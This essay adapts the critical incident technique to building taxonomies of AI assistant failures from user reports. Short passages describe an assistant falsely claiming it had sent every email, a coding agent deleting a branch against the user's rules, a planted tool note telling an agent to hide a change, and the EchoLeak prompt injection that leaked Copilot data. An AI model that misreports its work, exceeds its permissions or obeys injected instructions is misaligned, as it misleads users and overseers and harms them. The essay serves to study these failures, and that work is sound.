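# Building taxonomies of AI assistant failures from user-reported critical incidents

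## What critical incidents are and how users came to report them

A critical incident is a specific event that clearly helped or hindered an activity in reaching its aim. In the critical incident technique, people describe such events and a researcher sorts their accounts into categories. The psychologist John Flanagan developed the technique in the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War and set it out formally in 1954. It spread from aviation to nursing, medicine, marketing and other fields. According to a 2005 review by Butterfield and colleagues, quoted in Spencer-Oatey's *Critical Incidents* (2013), industrial and organisational psychologists cited the 1954 paper more than any other article over four decades. To apply the technique to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, researchers ask users about particular conversations that went wrong and sort the reported failures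 into a taxonomy, a set of defined categories.

Suppose that the owner of a small catering firm sends in this account. The case is fictional.

> On Tuesday I asked the assistant to move my Friday deliveries to Saturday and email the eleven customers. It replied that it had emailed all eleven. On Friday morning one of them rang to ask where her lunch was. I opened my sent mail and found only seven messages. I lost two orders. If the assistant had told me it had emailed only seven, I would have phoned the other four myself.

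A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which developers run on a model to measure its performance. The assistant's developer might get a score of 94 per cent on 200 email tasks. The caterer's conversation is not among the 200. If the people who wrote the tasks never thought of a batch of emails that goes out only in part, the score won't reflect that problem. If one task does cover it, the failure lowers the score by only half a percentage point, and nobody will notice it without reading the individual results.

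The developer would learn little more from the thumbs-down button under a reply. On Tuesday the caterer had no reason to press it, because the message looked like good news. By Friday she would have to scroll back to find the reply, and the developer couldn't tell from her click whether she disliked the wording or had lost business because of it.

In a structured report, she would state what she wanted, what the assistant did, what happened afterwards and how she found out. She could attach the transcript, which is the stored text of the conversation, including any record of the assistant's actions. A developer might see from the transcript that the mail tool returned four errors which the assistant left out of its summary, or that the assistant never tried to send the four messages, and would need to fix these two faults differently.

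The trustworthiness of a taxonomy built from such reports depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which the procedure gives the same result when it is repeated or when other people carry it out. If one analyst files the caterer's account under "false claim of finished work" and a colleague files it under "email tool error", reliability is poor. Validity is the degree to which the taxonomy matches the failures that really occur. Analysts can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because the four emails may have gone out from another account, or worse failures may have gone unreported by people who never noticed them.

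It is unclear whether this procedure can reveal rare, serious failures of AI assistants that benchmarks miss. The method was developed in studies of aircraft cockpits and then of conventional software, so its early results apply to assistants only by analogy.

### Events instead of opinions

In 1941 the Army Air Forces were expanding fast and had too few trained flight surgeons to interview every candidate for air crew. *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) describes how psychologists planned their selection tests around 20 categories, which they drew from the reasons academic boards gave for eliminating students from primary flying training. These reasons were useful because they were in the flying instructors' own language.

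The psychologists asked airmen to describe situations in which they or somebody else had carried out a task well or badly, and to give the specific causes. They asked for events because asking people outright what a job required worked less well. Flanagan reported that participants often knew little about what decided success in their own work and tended to repeat "stereotypes" they had picked up in conversation. The resulting lists of requirements often just named every desirable human trait. *The Critical Incident Technique* (Woolsey, 1986), a guide for researchers in counselling, quotes one of the psychologists' prompts: pilots had to recall an occasion in combat flying when they "personally experienced disorientation or strong vertigo" and describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

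Flanagan did not think written records could replace observers' accounts, because he found that people could not interpret the records reliably unless first-hand observers supplemented them. He also thought check lists that students filled in during or just after a flight were better than accounts from memory. Both points apply to AI assistants, whose developers have enormous numbers of transcripts but seldom know what happened to the user afterward.

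Paul Fitts, who edited the programme's volume on equipment design, used pilots' accounts to study the machines. In 1947 he and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, gathered through interviews and written reports. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022), they concluded that "pilot error" was really a mismatch between how other people assumed pilots should work and how pilots did work. An old newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, describes what is probably the same study, though it names no researchers. In that account, half of the errors were operating the wrong control. One error in eight was confusing the flap and wheel controls, which in most aircraft were in the same area and sometimes had the same shape.

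Fitts and Jones describe the procedure in detail in their companion report on instruments, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They asked pilots to describe an error they had made, or seen someone else make, in reading or interpreting an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions. They interviewed fifty pilots individually and fifty more in groups of five to ten, and collected further accounts on printed forms. Every report was anonymous, and they accepted only detailed, factual accounts from the pilot who had made the error or from an eyewitness.

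The 270 accounts fell into nine categories. The largest, at 18 per cent, covered instruments on which the pilot had to combine several pointers, or a pointer and a number in a small window. In this category, 36 pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. In one account, the copilot of a B-25 bomber, coming in to land on a very dark night, descended past the height at which he should have levelled off and kept going until the pilot took over. The altimeter had about 2,000 scale intervals on one dial with three pointers, and most of the errors came from the pointers for thousands and tens of thousands of feet.

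Thirty-six such stories point to a fault in the dial, whereas a single one might be explained by one man's carelessness. This is good evidence that user reports can expose a dangerous fault and its likely cause. It is weaker evidence that they can expose rare faults, because the 1,000-foot error was the most common specific error in the collection.

Error categories developed for one kind of machine may not suit another. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the 1947 questions to driving and computers. The categories for control errors carried over fairly well, but those for errors in reading instruments carried over less well. An assistant that writes prose and sends emails differs even more from a cockpit, which is a reason to build its taxonomy from new reports.

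### Flanagan's definition and the five steps

Flanagan (1954) gave the procedure its lasting form in *The critical incident technique*. The paper defines an incident, as quoted by Spencer-Oatey, as "any observable human activity that is sufficiently complete in itself" to support inferences about the person performing it. Critical incidents are "extreme behavior, either outstandingly effective or ineffective" in achieving the activity's aims. Flanagan restricted the technique to extremes because observers identify them more accurately than near-average behaviour.

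"Extreme" here refers to the behaviour's effect, so an extreme failure need not be rare. The definition also assumes a human actor. Many of the pilots in the 1947 study had made the error they reported, so they knew what they had meant to do. A user who reports an assistant's failure is closer to a supervisor judging someone else's work by its results. Flanagan rated supervisors as generally better informants than participants, but his supervisors watched many people do the same job, while the caterer sees only her own conversations.

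Later writers disputed the idea that observers simply find critical incidents. Tripp (1993), another author in Spencer-Oatey's compilation, argues that people create a critical incident by judging an event significant. This is partly true of failure reports. Anyone with access to the mailbox can count the missing emails, but how serious it is to lose four of them depends on the business.

The procedure has five steps. The middle column below follows Woolsey's account of them. The right-hand column is an extrapolation to AI assistants, which none of this early work involved.

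| Step | What the researcher does | What it means for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | States in simple, everyday words what the activity is for | The assistant does what the user asked and gives a true account of what it did |
| Specifications | Decides who reports, on which situations, and what makes an event important enough | Users report single conversations in which the assistant's behaviour had a consequence they can describe |
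| Collection | Interviews people or gives them a written form, with questions tried out beforehand | Users fill in a form soon after the event and attach the transcript |
| Analysis | Sorts the accounts into categories suited to the intended use of the results | Analysts group reports by what the assistant did, if developers are to repair it |
| Interpretation | Reports the categories and the people to whom they apply | The write-up names the users, assistants and dates covered, and gives no failure rate |

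Woolsey found the first step, defining the aim of the activity, among the hardest. For a study of friendship, experts told her that the aim was "social support", which was too vague to help people recall incidents. She asked instead for incidents that had strengthened or deepened the bond with a close friend. In a colleague's study of grief, experts could not agree whether counsellors should aim for "recovery" or "progress". People can disagree about the aim of an AI assistant in the same way. When an assistant declines a request, the user may see a failure while the developer sees the product working as intended, and sorting the reports carefully afterwards will not settle whose aim counts.

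### Users become the reporters

The technique came to software through research on manuals. Wixon, Williges and colleagues (1986) used critical incidents to collect end users' reactions to online and printed documentation and present them to the designers. Later researchers cite this study, *An Evaluation of Critical Incidents for Software Documentation Design*, under Elisa del Galdo's name. In usability laboratories, however, it became normal for a trained evaluator to watch the user and write down the incidents.

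In *Remote Evaluation* (1996), Hartson, Castillo and colleagues, most of them at Virginia Tech, had users identify critical incidents themselves. They did so because people were now using software over networks, far from any laboratory, in working conditions that were hard to reproduce in one. There was also a precedent, since Fitts and Jones's subjects had identified their own incidents.

Hartson and colleagues put a "Report CI" button on every screen of an application. When something went wrong, the user clicked it, and the software stored a marker with the state of the system and the task, and a recording of the screen. It sent these over the network to the developers, whose evaluators turned them into a list of usability problems. Hartson and colleagues preferred this to the alternatives for reasons that still apply. Questionnaires captured reactions while they were fresh, but only to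 questions that somebody had written in advance. Automatic logs recorded keystrokes and mouse movements, but not the most important fact, that the user was in trouble at that moment. Only the user knew this, and would soon forget it, so analysts working from logs had to reconstruct it by searching for patterns.

In a small trial that followed, three users without usability training heard a five-minute lecture, watched a ten-minute demonstration and then worked with a program for handling digital photographs. They pressed the space bar to sound a gong whenever they met a critical incident. The experimenters cut a clip of about 60 seconds around each gong and gave the clips to usability experts. Without knowing what the user was trying to do, the experts had difficulty even guessing what was happening. Once they had the user's spoken account of the task, they could generally name the design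 flaw. The trial was informal and produced no quantitative data. The researchers also defined a critical incident as anything a user marked as one, so they could learn nothing about false alarms.

The finding about context matters most for assistants. A transcript usually includes the user's request, so a developer reading it has more context than the experts who watched only screen clips in 1996. But it leaves out events outside the conversation, such as the phone call on Friday morning.

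Castillo, Hartson and Hix (1997) called the approach the user-reported critical incident method. In *The User-Reported Critical Incident Method at a Glance*, they list its distinguishing features: real users, working on everyday tasks in their normal surroundings, report their own critical incidents without interacting with an evaluator during the session. They argued that neither laboratory testing nor any other remote method met all their criteria, though they were assessing their own invention. Their assessment also assumed that ordinary users can recognise a critical incident. In *Trusting Remote Users… Can They Identify Problems Without Involving Usability Experts?*, Castillo and Hartson examined that assumption directly.

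### Kinds of events, not rates

Flanagan's method describes kinds of events but does not estimate how often they happen. Woolsey says the main purpose of a critical incident study is to cover the subject completely, so including some people with each important characteristic matters more than having a sample that mirrors the population. This suits a search for unfamiliar failures because researchers can seek out users in unusual situations. However, researchers usually stop collecting reports once new ones add almost no new categories, so they may well miss rare kinds of failure that would have appeared later.

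Counts of reported errors don't show how likely errors are without a denominator, such as the amount of flying in each condition. Fitts and Jones had reports of 140 instrument errors from day flights and 80 from night flights, but because most flying took place by day, they concluded that errors were somewhat more likely at night. For an AI assistant, the denominator is the number of conversations or users among which the reported failures occurred, and the reports don't contain that number.

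Pilots returned 524 printed forms, and only 187 described an error in interpreting an instrument, a substantially smaller share than described an error with the controls. The Aero Medical Laboratory report suggests that pilots may have made fewer mistakes with instruments, or that such mistakes may often have gone unnoticed or been harder to remember and describe. The forms could not show which explanation was right, and a denominator would not have helped. Similarly, a developer with forty reports of rude replies and four of emails that never went out could not tell from those counts whether rude replies were more common or just easier to notice, remember and describe.

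## Defining an incident and designing the report form

The caterer lost two orders, so her case is easy to classify as an incident. Suppose instead that she had checked her sent mail on Tuesday evening, found only seven messages, and phoned the other four customers herself. Every customer would have known about the new delivery day, but the assistant's behavior would have been the same. Researchers have to decide whether they want reports like this before they write the form's questions.

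### What counts as critical

Regulators and incident collections disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared their definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. The European Union's AI Act sets a similar test for the "serious incidents" that companies must report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, also accepts near harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if no harm follows.

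There is good reason to keep a legal duty to report narrow, but a failure taxonomy should include near misses, because the developer has the same fault to repair whether or not the user caught the error before it caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

A form that accepts near misses must record what happened separately from what could have happened. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) did this for 30 episodes that users of AI coding agents described in public bug reports. Coding agents are assistants that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In one episode, Google's Gemini CLI deleted a branch, a separate line of work in a software project, although the user had set rules against it. The user restored the branch from a remote copy, so the damage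 stayed local. Yan still rated the action's potential for harm as high, because nobody can restore a deleted branch that existed on only one machine. To limit hindsight bias, Yan rated each action's potential for harm from a description of the action alone, before coding its outcome.

Surprise is a weaker test than harm, since an assistant can surprise its user with a joke. Yan accepted a report only if it showed what the user wanted and what limits the user expected the agent to stay within. The agent's action, or a change in its controls, also had to have real consequences. Finally, either the agent had to have apparently crossed a limit, or the user's attempt to stop it or recover had to have failed. This rule excluded false statements that led to no consequential action by the agent. That makes sense for coding agents, but it would be a mistake for an assistant that gives advice, because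 the user often takes the consequential action.

Defining an incident as any failed goal would admit too many reports. Many people have asked three times for a better opening paragraph and given up, and a collection full of such reports would make the caterer's hard to find. A workable instruction to users might be: "Tell us about a conversation in which something the assistant did, or failed to do, caused you or someone else to lose something that mattered, would have done so if nobody had caught it, or went beyond what you had allowed."

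Some users will describe a recurring problem instead of a single event ("it keeps forgetting that I'm allergic to nuts"). *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (2026), an interview study of online freelancers, counted a clearly described recurring pattern as an incident, but kept general beliefs separate and gave them less weight. For assistants, it is probably better to ask about the most recent occasion, which should have a transcript. Researchers also have to decide how to count repeats. Yan's 30 episodes came from 24 families of technical fault. Yan kept each account but did not treat accounts from the same family as independent evidence.

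### Whether to ask for good incidents

Flanagan wanted both kinds, but Castillo and Hartson, in *Remote Usability Testing Methods a la Carte*, ask software users to report difficulties.

The best argument for collecting successes is that they provide a baseline for the failures. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) asked students for both good and bad conversations with ChatGPT. Students wrote an average of 6.11 messages in failed conversations, compared with 3.12 in successful ones. The drawback is that successes soon outnumber everything else. Of the 194 conversations analysed, 149 showed no failure.

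Researchers looking for rare, serious failures could reasonably limit the successes they ask for to occasions when a person, a setting or the assistant itself stopped something bad from happening. In one example from Yan's collection, a tool added a note to its output with a false claim about who had changed a file and an instruction to hide this from the user. A second agent working on the task treated the note as an attack and checked the files again. A developer can learn about both the fault and the check that worked from a report like that.

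### Whom to ask and when

Developers' automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Those people may have been engineers rather than ordinary users, so the figure shows only that human reports add something to automated monitoring.

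A fixed panel is the easiest group to work with because researchers know its size, can train its members and can go back to them with questions. But panels are small, and a few dozen people will encounter only a limited range of problems. An open call reaches more people and might bring in a use of the assistant that no researcher would have thought to recruit for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a standing public channel through which anyone who suspects a problem with a deployed system can report it, with the organisers combining the reports over time.

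However, it brings in only people who know about it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that many researchers who look for AI flaws were unaware of the existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary users are probably no better informed. Yan's reporters were mostly experienced developers, who could read logs and sometimes the agent's source code.

Recruiting affected groups directly, for instance through a patients' association or a tenants' advice centre, can fill some of these gaps. Some people harmed by a failure never used the assistant, like the customer who was waiting for her lunch. Sidhu and colleagues' proposed report template has a field for the number of non-users affected. None of these studies compared recruitment methods, so the case for combining a panel, an open call and targeted recruitment rests on reasoning alone.

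The remaining choice is what triggers a report. With voluntary reporting, users have nothing to do on an ordinary day and can still report a rare event, but they decide what is worth reporting. A daily prompt maintains the habit and shortens the delay between incident and report, which matters because memory fades and changes. It also encourages filler on uneventful days. Ojewale and colleagues used a mild version, encouraging students to log at least one conversation a day without setting a quota.

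Software can also pick conversations at random and ask the user how each one turned out. Ojewale and colleagues suggest doing this in addition to collecting voluntary reports, so that researchers can compare the failure rates in the two sets. A few hundred randomly chosen conversations will probably contain no rare failures, but they can show how far the voluntary reports differ from everyday use.

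Some researchers collect all of a user's conversations instead of selected incidents. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. Complete histories provide the total needed to calculate how often failures occur, which voluntary reports lack. But like any transcript, they don't show what happened after the conversation.

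A sensible design would let users report at any time and add an occasional random check. Reporting has to stay open because users discover some failures late. In one of Yan's cases, Claude Code put an invisible character into a file, and the user noticed only days later, after the damaged file had reached the backups.

### The form, field by field

The form below has nine fields, filled in here as the caterer might have done it.

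| Field | What the form asks | The caterer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What were you trying to get done? | Move Friday's deliveries to Saturday and tell eleven customers |
| What the assistant did | What did it write or do? Please don't explain why. | It wrote that it had emailed all eleven. My sent mail shows seven. |
| Consequence | What happened as a result? | A customer waited for her lunch on Friday. I lost two orders. |
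| Discovery | When did it happen, and when and how did you find out? | It happened on Tuesday. I found out on Friday, when she rang. |
| Severity | What did it cost, and what could it have cost? | Two orders. I could have lost all four customers. |
| Model and version | Which assistant and version was it? | I don't know. |
| Tools and permissions | What could it reach, and what had you allowed or forbidden? | My mailbox. I thought it would warn me if an email failed. |
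| Transcript | Can you attach the conversation, or part of it? | Attached, without my customers' names |
| Consent | Who may read this, for what purpose and for how long? | Researchers and the developer, for one year, with no quotations |

The form asks for the user's aim first because the other answers make little sense without it. A short question about why the user expected something different also helps, because in 23 of Yan's 30 episodes the expectation had a definite basis, such as the product's documentation, a setting, a written instruction or the agent's earlier behaviour.

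The user should describe the event before seeing any categories. In their form, Longpre and colleagues moved the impact categories ahead of the detailed description to guide the person writing it. That order suits a form meant to send each report to the right team. In a study that builds its categories from the reports, it would encourage people to fit their accounts to categories the researchers had already chosen.

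Sidhu and colleagues' template has a good instruction for the description: "Describe observable system behaviour. Avoid causal explanations." Suspected causes go in a separate field. The template also has fields for the start date and the detection date, each with boxes for "known", "estimated" and "unknown". Recording both dates is useful because the gap between them shows how long the incident went unnoticed. In 16 of Yan's 30 episodes, the user noticed only after the damage, and no report described anyone noticing before the action began.

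The severity question is safer if it asks for facts such as money, hours or injuries, and analysts apply a scale later. Longpre and colleagues separate harm to individuals from harm to society because academic researchers told them that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but become severe across millions. The caterer can report only harm to herself and her customers, so her form doesn't ask about harm to society.

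Few users can name the version of the assistant they used. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or another company's product. Software can often fill in the version for them. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated chat histories, ChatGPT's exported data include a conversation ID, the time and the model used.

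The question on permissions needs two parts, one for the setting and one for what the user thought it meant. The Gemini user whose branch disappeared had written 14 rules to block dangerous commands and had checked that the program listed them as active. The program loaded the rules but did not enforce them on the relevant commands. Only three of Yan's episodes were breakdowns of this kind. In 17, the control worked as designed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. A form that recorded only the setting would miss the gap between what the control did and what these users understood, and would make the users look careless or the software look broken.

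Report forms increasingly need a question about whether an AI helped write the report. Two of the reports in Yan's collection included a disclosure that an AI had helped draft them, and an agent had written a third. Yan used these reports as evidence about the incident but not about what the user had been thinking.

### How it compares with other proposals

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for much more technical detail, because they want to find causes. They look for causes in the design and training of the system, in the circumstances of the task, and in the agent's handling of it, where it may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. Their incident report would include:

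- a redacted log of the agent's activity;
- the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system;
- run-time settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies;
- for each tool, its version, the actions it made possible and the access it required.

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers discovered and Microsoft then fixed, illustrates why incident reports need information about causes. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. The public notices described what happened but not why Copilot complied. To find out, investigators would need the full logs, the model's written reasoning and the records of Microsoft's changes to its defences.

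A caterer can't supply any of that, and Ezell and colleagues don't expect her to. They want developers to keep the complete records and share them with investigators on request. Her report should give the conversation ID and the time so that the developer can find the right records. She may have to report quickly, because Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a failure discovered after six weeks may no longer have any records. Their lists also include the user's prompts but have no separate entry for what the user meant by them, which only she can provide.

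Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form for anyone reporting a flaw in any AI system. They first compared 12 existing forms and proposals, which had 4 to 20 required fields and 7 to 53 fields in total. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted detail. The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields. The six required ones cover who is reporting, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Early in the form, people say whether harm has already occurred and whether somebody with bad intentions could exploit the flaw, and their answers determine which later questions appear. They can send the finished report to several developers and databases at once.

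None of the six required fields covers what the user was trying to do, which a security researcher who provoked a flaw on purpose has little need to report. Longpre and colleagues tested their prototypes with such researchers, who filed reports on flaws they had already found, and left the effect on reporting rates to future work. So there is no evidence yet on whether someone like the caterer would finish the form. Until there is, it is prudent to require as little as possible. Of the nine fields above, the user has to write only the first four and make a choice about consent. Software can supply the version, and the rest can be optional.

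### A trial with 26 students

The closest example of such a study is the *MonitrLLM* pilot, for which Ojewale and colleagues built a browser extension that runs beside ChatGPT. When a student clicks its icon, a form opens with five fields: a description of the conversation, its purpose, how it went, a link to the conversation and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The system uses the link to fetch the full transcript and stores it with the answers. Students need no account because the extension gives each browser a random identifier. They can view or delete their reports at any time.

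Twenty-six students at a university in the north-eastern United States submitted 206 reports over two weeks, with a raffle for six $50 gift cards as the reward. The researchers had to drop 12 reports because the links had stopped working. Saving each transcript when it arrived would have prevented this loss. That left 194 conversations from 25 students.

Two of the researchers read each conversation alongside the student's account and counted it as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that the student had not reached the goal. Satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, but the reported failure rate was 23.1 per cent (45 of 194 conversations, which is closer to 23.2). Ratings can miss problems. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that the answers were wrong about a tenth of the time, with inaccurate facts and citations.

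Conversations with follow-up prompts failed in 30.0 per cent of cases, against 12.0 per cent for those with a single exchange. Ojewale and colleagues see this as a warning to developers who treat long conversations as a sign of engagement. The warning is fair, but long conversations may not cause the failures. A failure can lengthen a conversation, because a student whose first answer is useless has to write again. Harder tasks may also lead to both more follow-ups and more failures. Coding had the highest rate of follow-up and one of the highest rates of failure.

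The researchers sorted the 45 failures into six types:

| Failure type | What happened | Reports | Share of failures | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation and reframing | The model answered a different question | 15 | 33.3% | 2.80 |
| Unspecified dissatisfaction | The student was unhappy, but the evidence did not show why | 11 | 24.4% | 3.18 |
| Friction and non-convergence | Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 | 22.2% | 2.60 |
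| Factual error or hallucination | The model gave wrong or invented information | 7 | 15.6% | 3.57 |
| Refusal or capability limit | The model declined or could not do the task | 1 | 2.2% | 4.00 |
| Missing grounding or citation | The model failed to give adequate sources on request | 1 | 2.2% | 4.00 |

This study of an AI assistant gives direct evidence that a short form with a transcript can uncover failures that ratings don't show. It gives much weaker evidence about how often assistants fail, because the students came from one university and sent in only conversations they found worth reflecting on. The researchers set the categories and wrote the form without the students, although the project aimed to evaluate on a community's own terms.

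The reliability of the table is also unknown. The two coders worked independently, calculated their percentage agreement and then resolved every disagreement through discussion, but the paper does not report the agreement figure. Two of the categories contain only one report each, so a single changed coding decision could remove a failure type.

None of the six types is a serious harm. The closest are invented references and hours of wasted work. The students may have encountered nothing worse in two weeks. But the form did not ask what happened afterwards, 194 conversations are a small sample for finding rare harms, and the researchers had told the students not to submit sensitive or private conversations.

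### Making a vague report usable

Nearly a quarter of the failures went into the "unspecified" category. Ojewale and colleagues suggest asking users to say more when they report low satisfaction. The same remedy helps with reports that sound specific and are not, such as this invented one:

> It hallucinated. Completely useless.

"Hallucinated" is a diagnosis, and the user is rarely in a position to make it. Four questions will usually recover the event behind it. What had you asked for? What exactly did the assistant tell you? How do you know it was wrong? What did you do because of it? With the answers, the report might read:

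> I uploaded my tenancy agreement and asked how much notice I had to give. The assistant said two months and cited clause 14. I gave two months' notice on 3 March. A week later my landlord wrote that I had to give three. I opened the agreement and saw that clause 14 is about pets and clause 9 requires three months. I have to pay an extra month's rent, £900. I hadn't checked the clause myself.

A coder can now see that the assistant gave a wrong answer with a false citation, that the tenant acted on it, and that someone else discovered the error. The developer can look for the cause. Three different failures would all have looked like "hallucination" to the tenant: the assistant may never have opened the file, may have read an older agreement from an earlier conversation, or may have read the right page and still produced the wrong number.

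The researcher must be able to reach the tenant to ask these questions, which conflicts with anonymity. Only 3 of the 12 schemes that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. A random identifier like the one in *MonitrLLM* offers a compromise if researchers add a message box, so that they can question users without learning their names.

### Privacy and the conversations that stay hidden

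The caterer's transcript contains the names and email addresses of eleven customers, none of whom agreed to take part in a study. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which describes the panel that also supplied the health conversations, shows one way to protect such people. Software in the participant's own browser removes names and contact details before anything leaves the computer. The researchers promise never to publish raw conversations, and participants can withdraw. The team still treats the cleaned data as sensitive and plans to give other academics access to only part of it, under an agreement that forbids them to identify anyone. This caution is justified because attackers can sometimes recover personal information from disguised data, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

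Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the caterer deletes every email address, an analyst can no longer see that the four missing ones contained a typing error. Replacing each address with a label such as "customer 8" preserves the sequence of events, and the software can first record whether the address was valid.

Consent works better when split into several choices. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss experiment on donating chatbot questions, some participants could choose which data to give, for what purpose, and where and for how long the researchers would store them. A failure study should also ask separately whether researchers may pass the report to the developer, who can trace a conversation ID to an account, and whether they may quote it. Yan paraphrased identifying passages even from public reports, because anyone can find a quoted passage with a search engine.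 The form also needs a warning about illegal material. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves child sexual abuse material and directs such cases to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime.

These protections matter for the results as well as for the participants, because the most serious failures are probably the least likely to be reported. People ask assistants about illness, debt, domestic violence and trouble with the police. A bad answer on these subjects can do far more damage than an invented reference, but these are also the conversations people would least like a stranger to read.

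That is an inference, and the available evidence partly weighs against it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, donated their chat logs. The study compared them with participants who did not donate. People who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to. However, the study compared people rather than conversations, and donors could remove passages first, so someone who donated intimate chats might still have removed the worst ones.

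Researchers can at least avoid excluding these cases themselves, as the *MonitrLLM* pilot's instructions did. A form can accept a written account without the transcript. It can also include a checkbox that reads "something serious went wrong and I would rather not describe it", with a choice of broad subject such as health or money. Coders can't classify a ticked box, but researchers can use the number of ticks to estimate roughly how much their taxonomy is missing and decide which subjects to look in.

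## Which failures users notice and which they miss

Users can report only the failures they notice. The caterer noticed the failure because a customer rang. If the four customers had bought lunch elsewhere without ringing, she might never have learned that their emails were missing.

To measure how many failures users miss, researchers need a record of failures other than the users' own reports. With conventional software, they can record the screen and compare the recording with those reports. The results are fairly encouraging, but they don't apply well to assistants, whose failures often have no visible sign on the screen.

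### The film database experiment

José Castillo ran the central experiment for his master's thesis, *The User-Reported Critical Incident Method for Remote Usability Evaluation* (1997), and Castillo and Hartson later described it in full. Twenty-four students from outside computer science each worked alone in a closed room on six searches of the Internet Movie Database, such as finding the titles of Steven Spielberg's four most recent films. They wrote their answers on a sheet for the experimenters to mark. When they had a problem, they clicked a "Report Incident" button and filled in a form. All had practised reporting for about 25 minutes beforehand, and half had also watched a training video with more examples.

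The experimenters recorded each student's screen and voice, watched all 24 one-hour tapes twice and found 97 critical incidents. The students had reported 66 of these (68 per cent) and missed 31. They had also sent eight reports of minor incidents that the experimenters could not find on the tapes. Castillo and Hartson concluded that these incidents were real to the students but left no visible trace, and excluded them because nobody could confirm them.

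Students and experimenters gave the same severity rating (low, medium or high) to 55 of the 66 shared incidents, or 83 per cent. The students rated six incidents lower than the experimenters did and five higher. Some students had become used to software that didn't work properly. One said, "I'm used to trying things four or five times in different ways", and added that once something worked, it was easy to forget the details of the first difficulty.

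Reports took 5.4 minutes on average, longer than the three minutes Castillo and Hartson had expected, and the slowest took more than twelve. Even so, 19 of the 24 students agreed that reporting did not interfere with their tasks, and all 24 wanted to be able to report problems this way. People who have spent only thirty seconds asking an assistant a question may be less willing to spend five minutes on a report.

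The students were told to report each incident immediately, but they sent 52 of their 74 reports (70 per cent) after the task had ended. The average delay grew with severity, from 24 seconds for minor incidents to four and a half minutes for severe ones. Castillo and Hartson suggest that students wanted to finish the task and understand the problem better before reporting it. Because of the delay, a planned recording of the two minutes before the click would usually have missed the incident. A report button for an AI assistant would have the same weakness if it saved only the last few messages.

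In a second phase, four people trained in usability methods tried to turn six reports into descriptions of design flaws. The two who worked from the text alone produced similar or related descriptions for five of the six. But the experimenters had picked complete and precise reports, so this result is weak evidence about the average report.

### A headline figure that is probably too low

Castillo and Hartson state that the student users identified 40 of the 52 incidents of medium or high severity, or 77 per cent, but their other numbers imply 47, or 90 per cent. They write that 26 of the 31 incidents the students missed were of low severity, which leaves only five missed incidents among the 52.

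The severity ratings probably explain the difference. The students reported 66 of the incidents on the tapes, but the published counts of reported incidents (21 high, 19 medium and 15 low) add up to 55. Students and experimenters also gave the same severity rating to 55 incidents, so Castillo and Hartson seem to have counted an incident as identified only if the student's rating matched theirs. They don't say this, but it makes all their totals consistent.

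| Severity, as the experimenters rated it | Incidents on tape | Reported with a matching rating (published counts) | Reported with any rating (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 52 | 40 (77%) | 47 (90%) |
| Low | 45 | 15 (33%) | 19 (42%) |
| All | 97 | 55 (57%) | 66 (68%) |

The inferred figures matter more for a failure taxonomy. An analyst can correct a severity rating, but cannot recover an incident that nobody reported.

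However, the 90 per cent figure comes from favourable conditions. The students had just practised looking for problems, and they knew that finding them was the purpose of the session. A failed film search is also usually easy to notice, because the title or the list doesn't appear. And the experimenters who decided what counted as an incident had invented the method, so Castillo and Hartson recommend repeating the study with separate experts.

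The figure also describes single occurrences, so if two students ran into the same flaw, Castillo and Hartson counted two incidents. One report is enough to reveal a flaw, so a group of users will find a larger share of the common flaws than any one of them reports. But if a failure happens to only one person in a month, the developer depends on that person noticing it.

### Comparisons with experts, logs and laboratory tests

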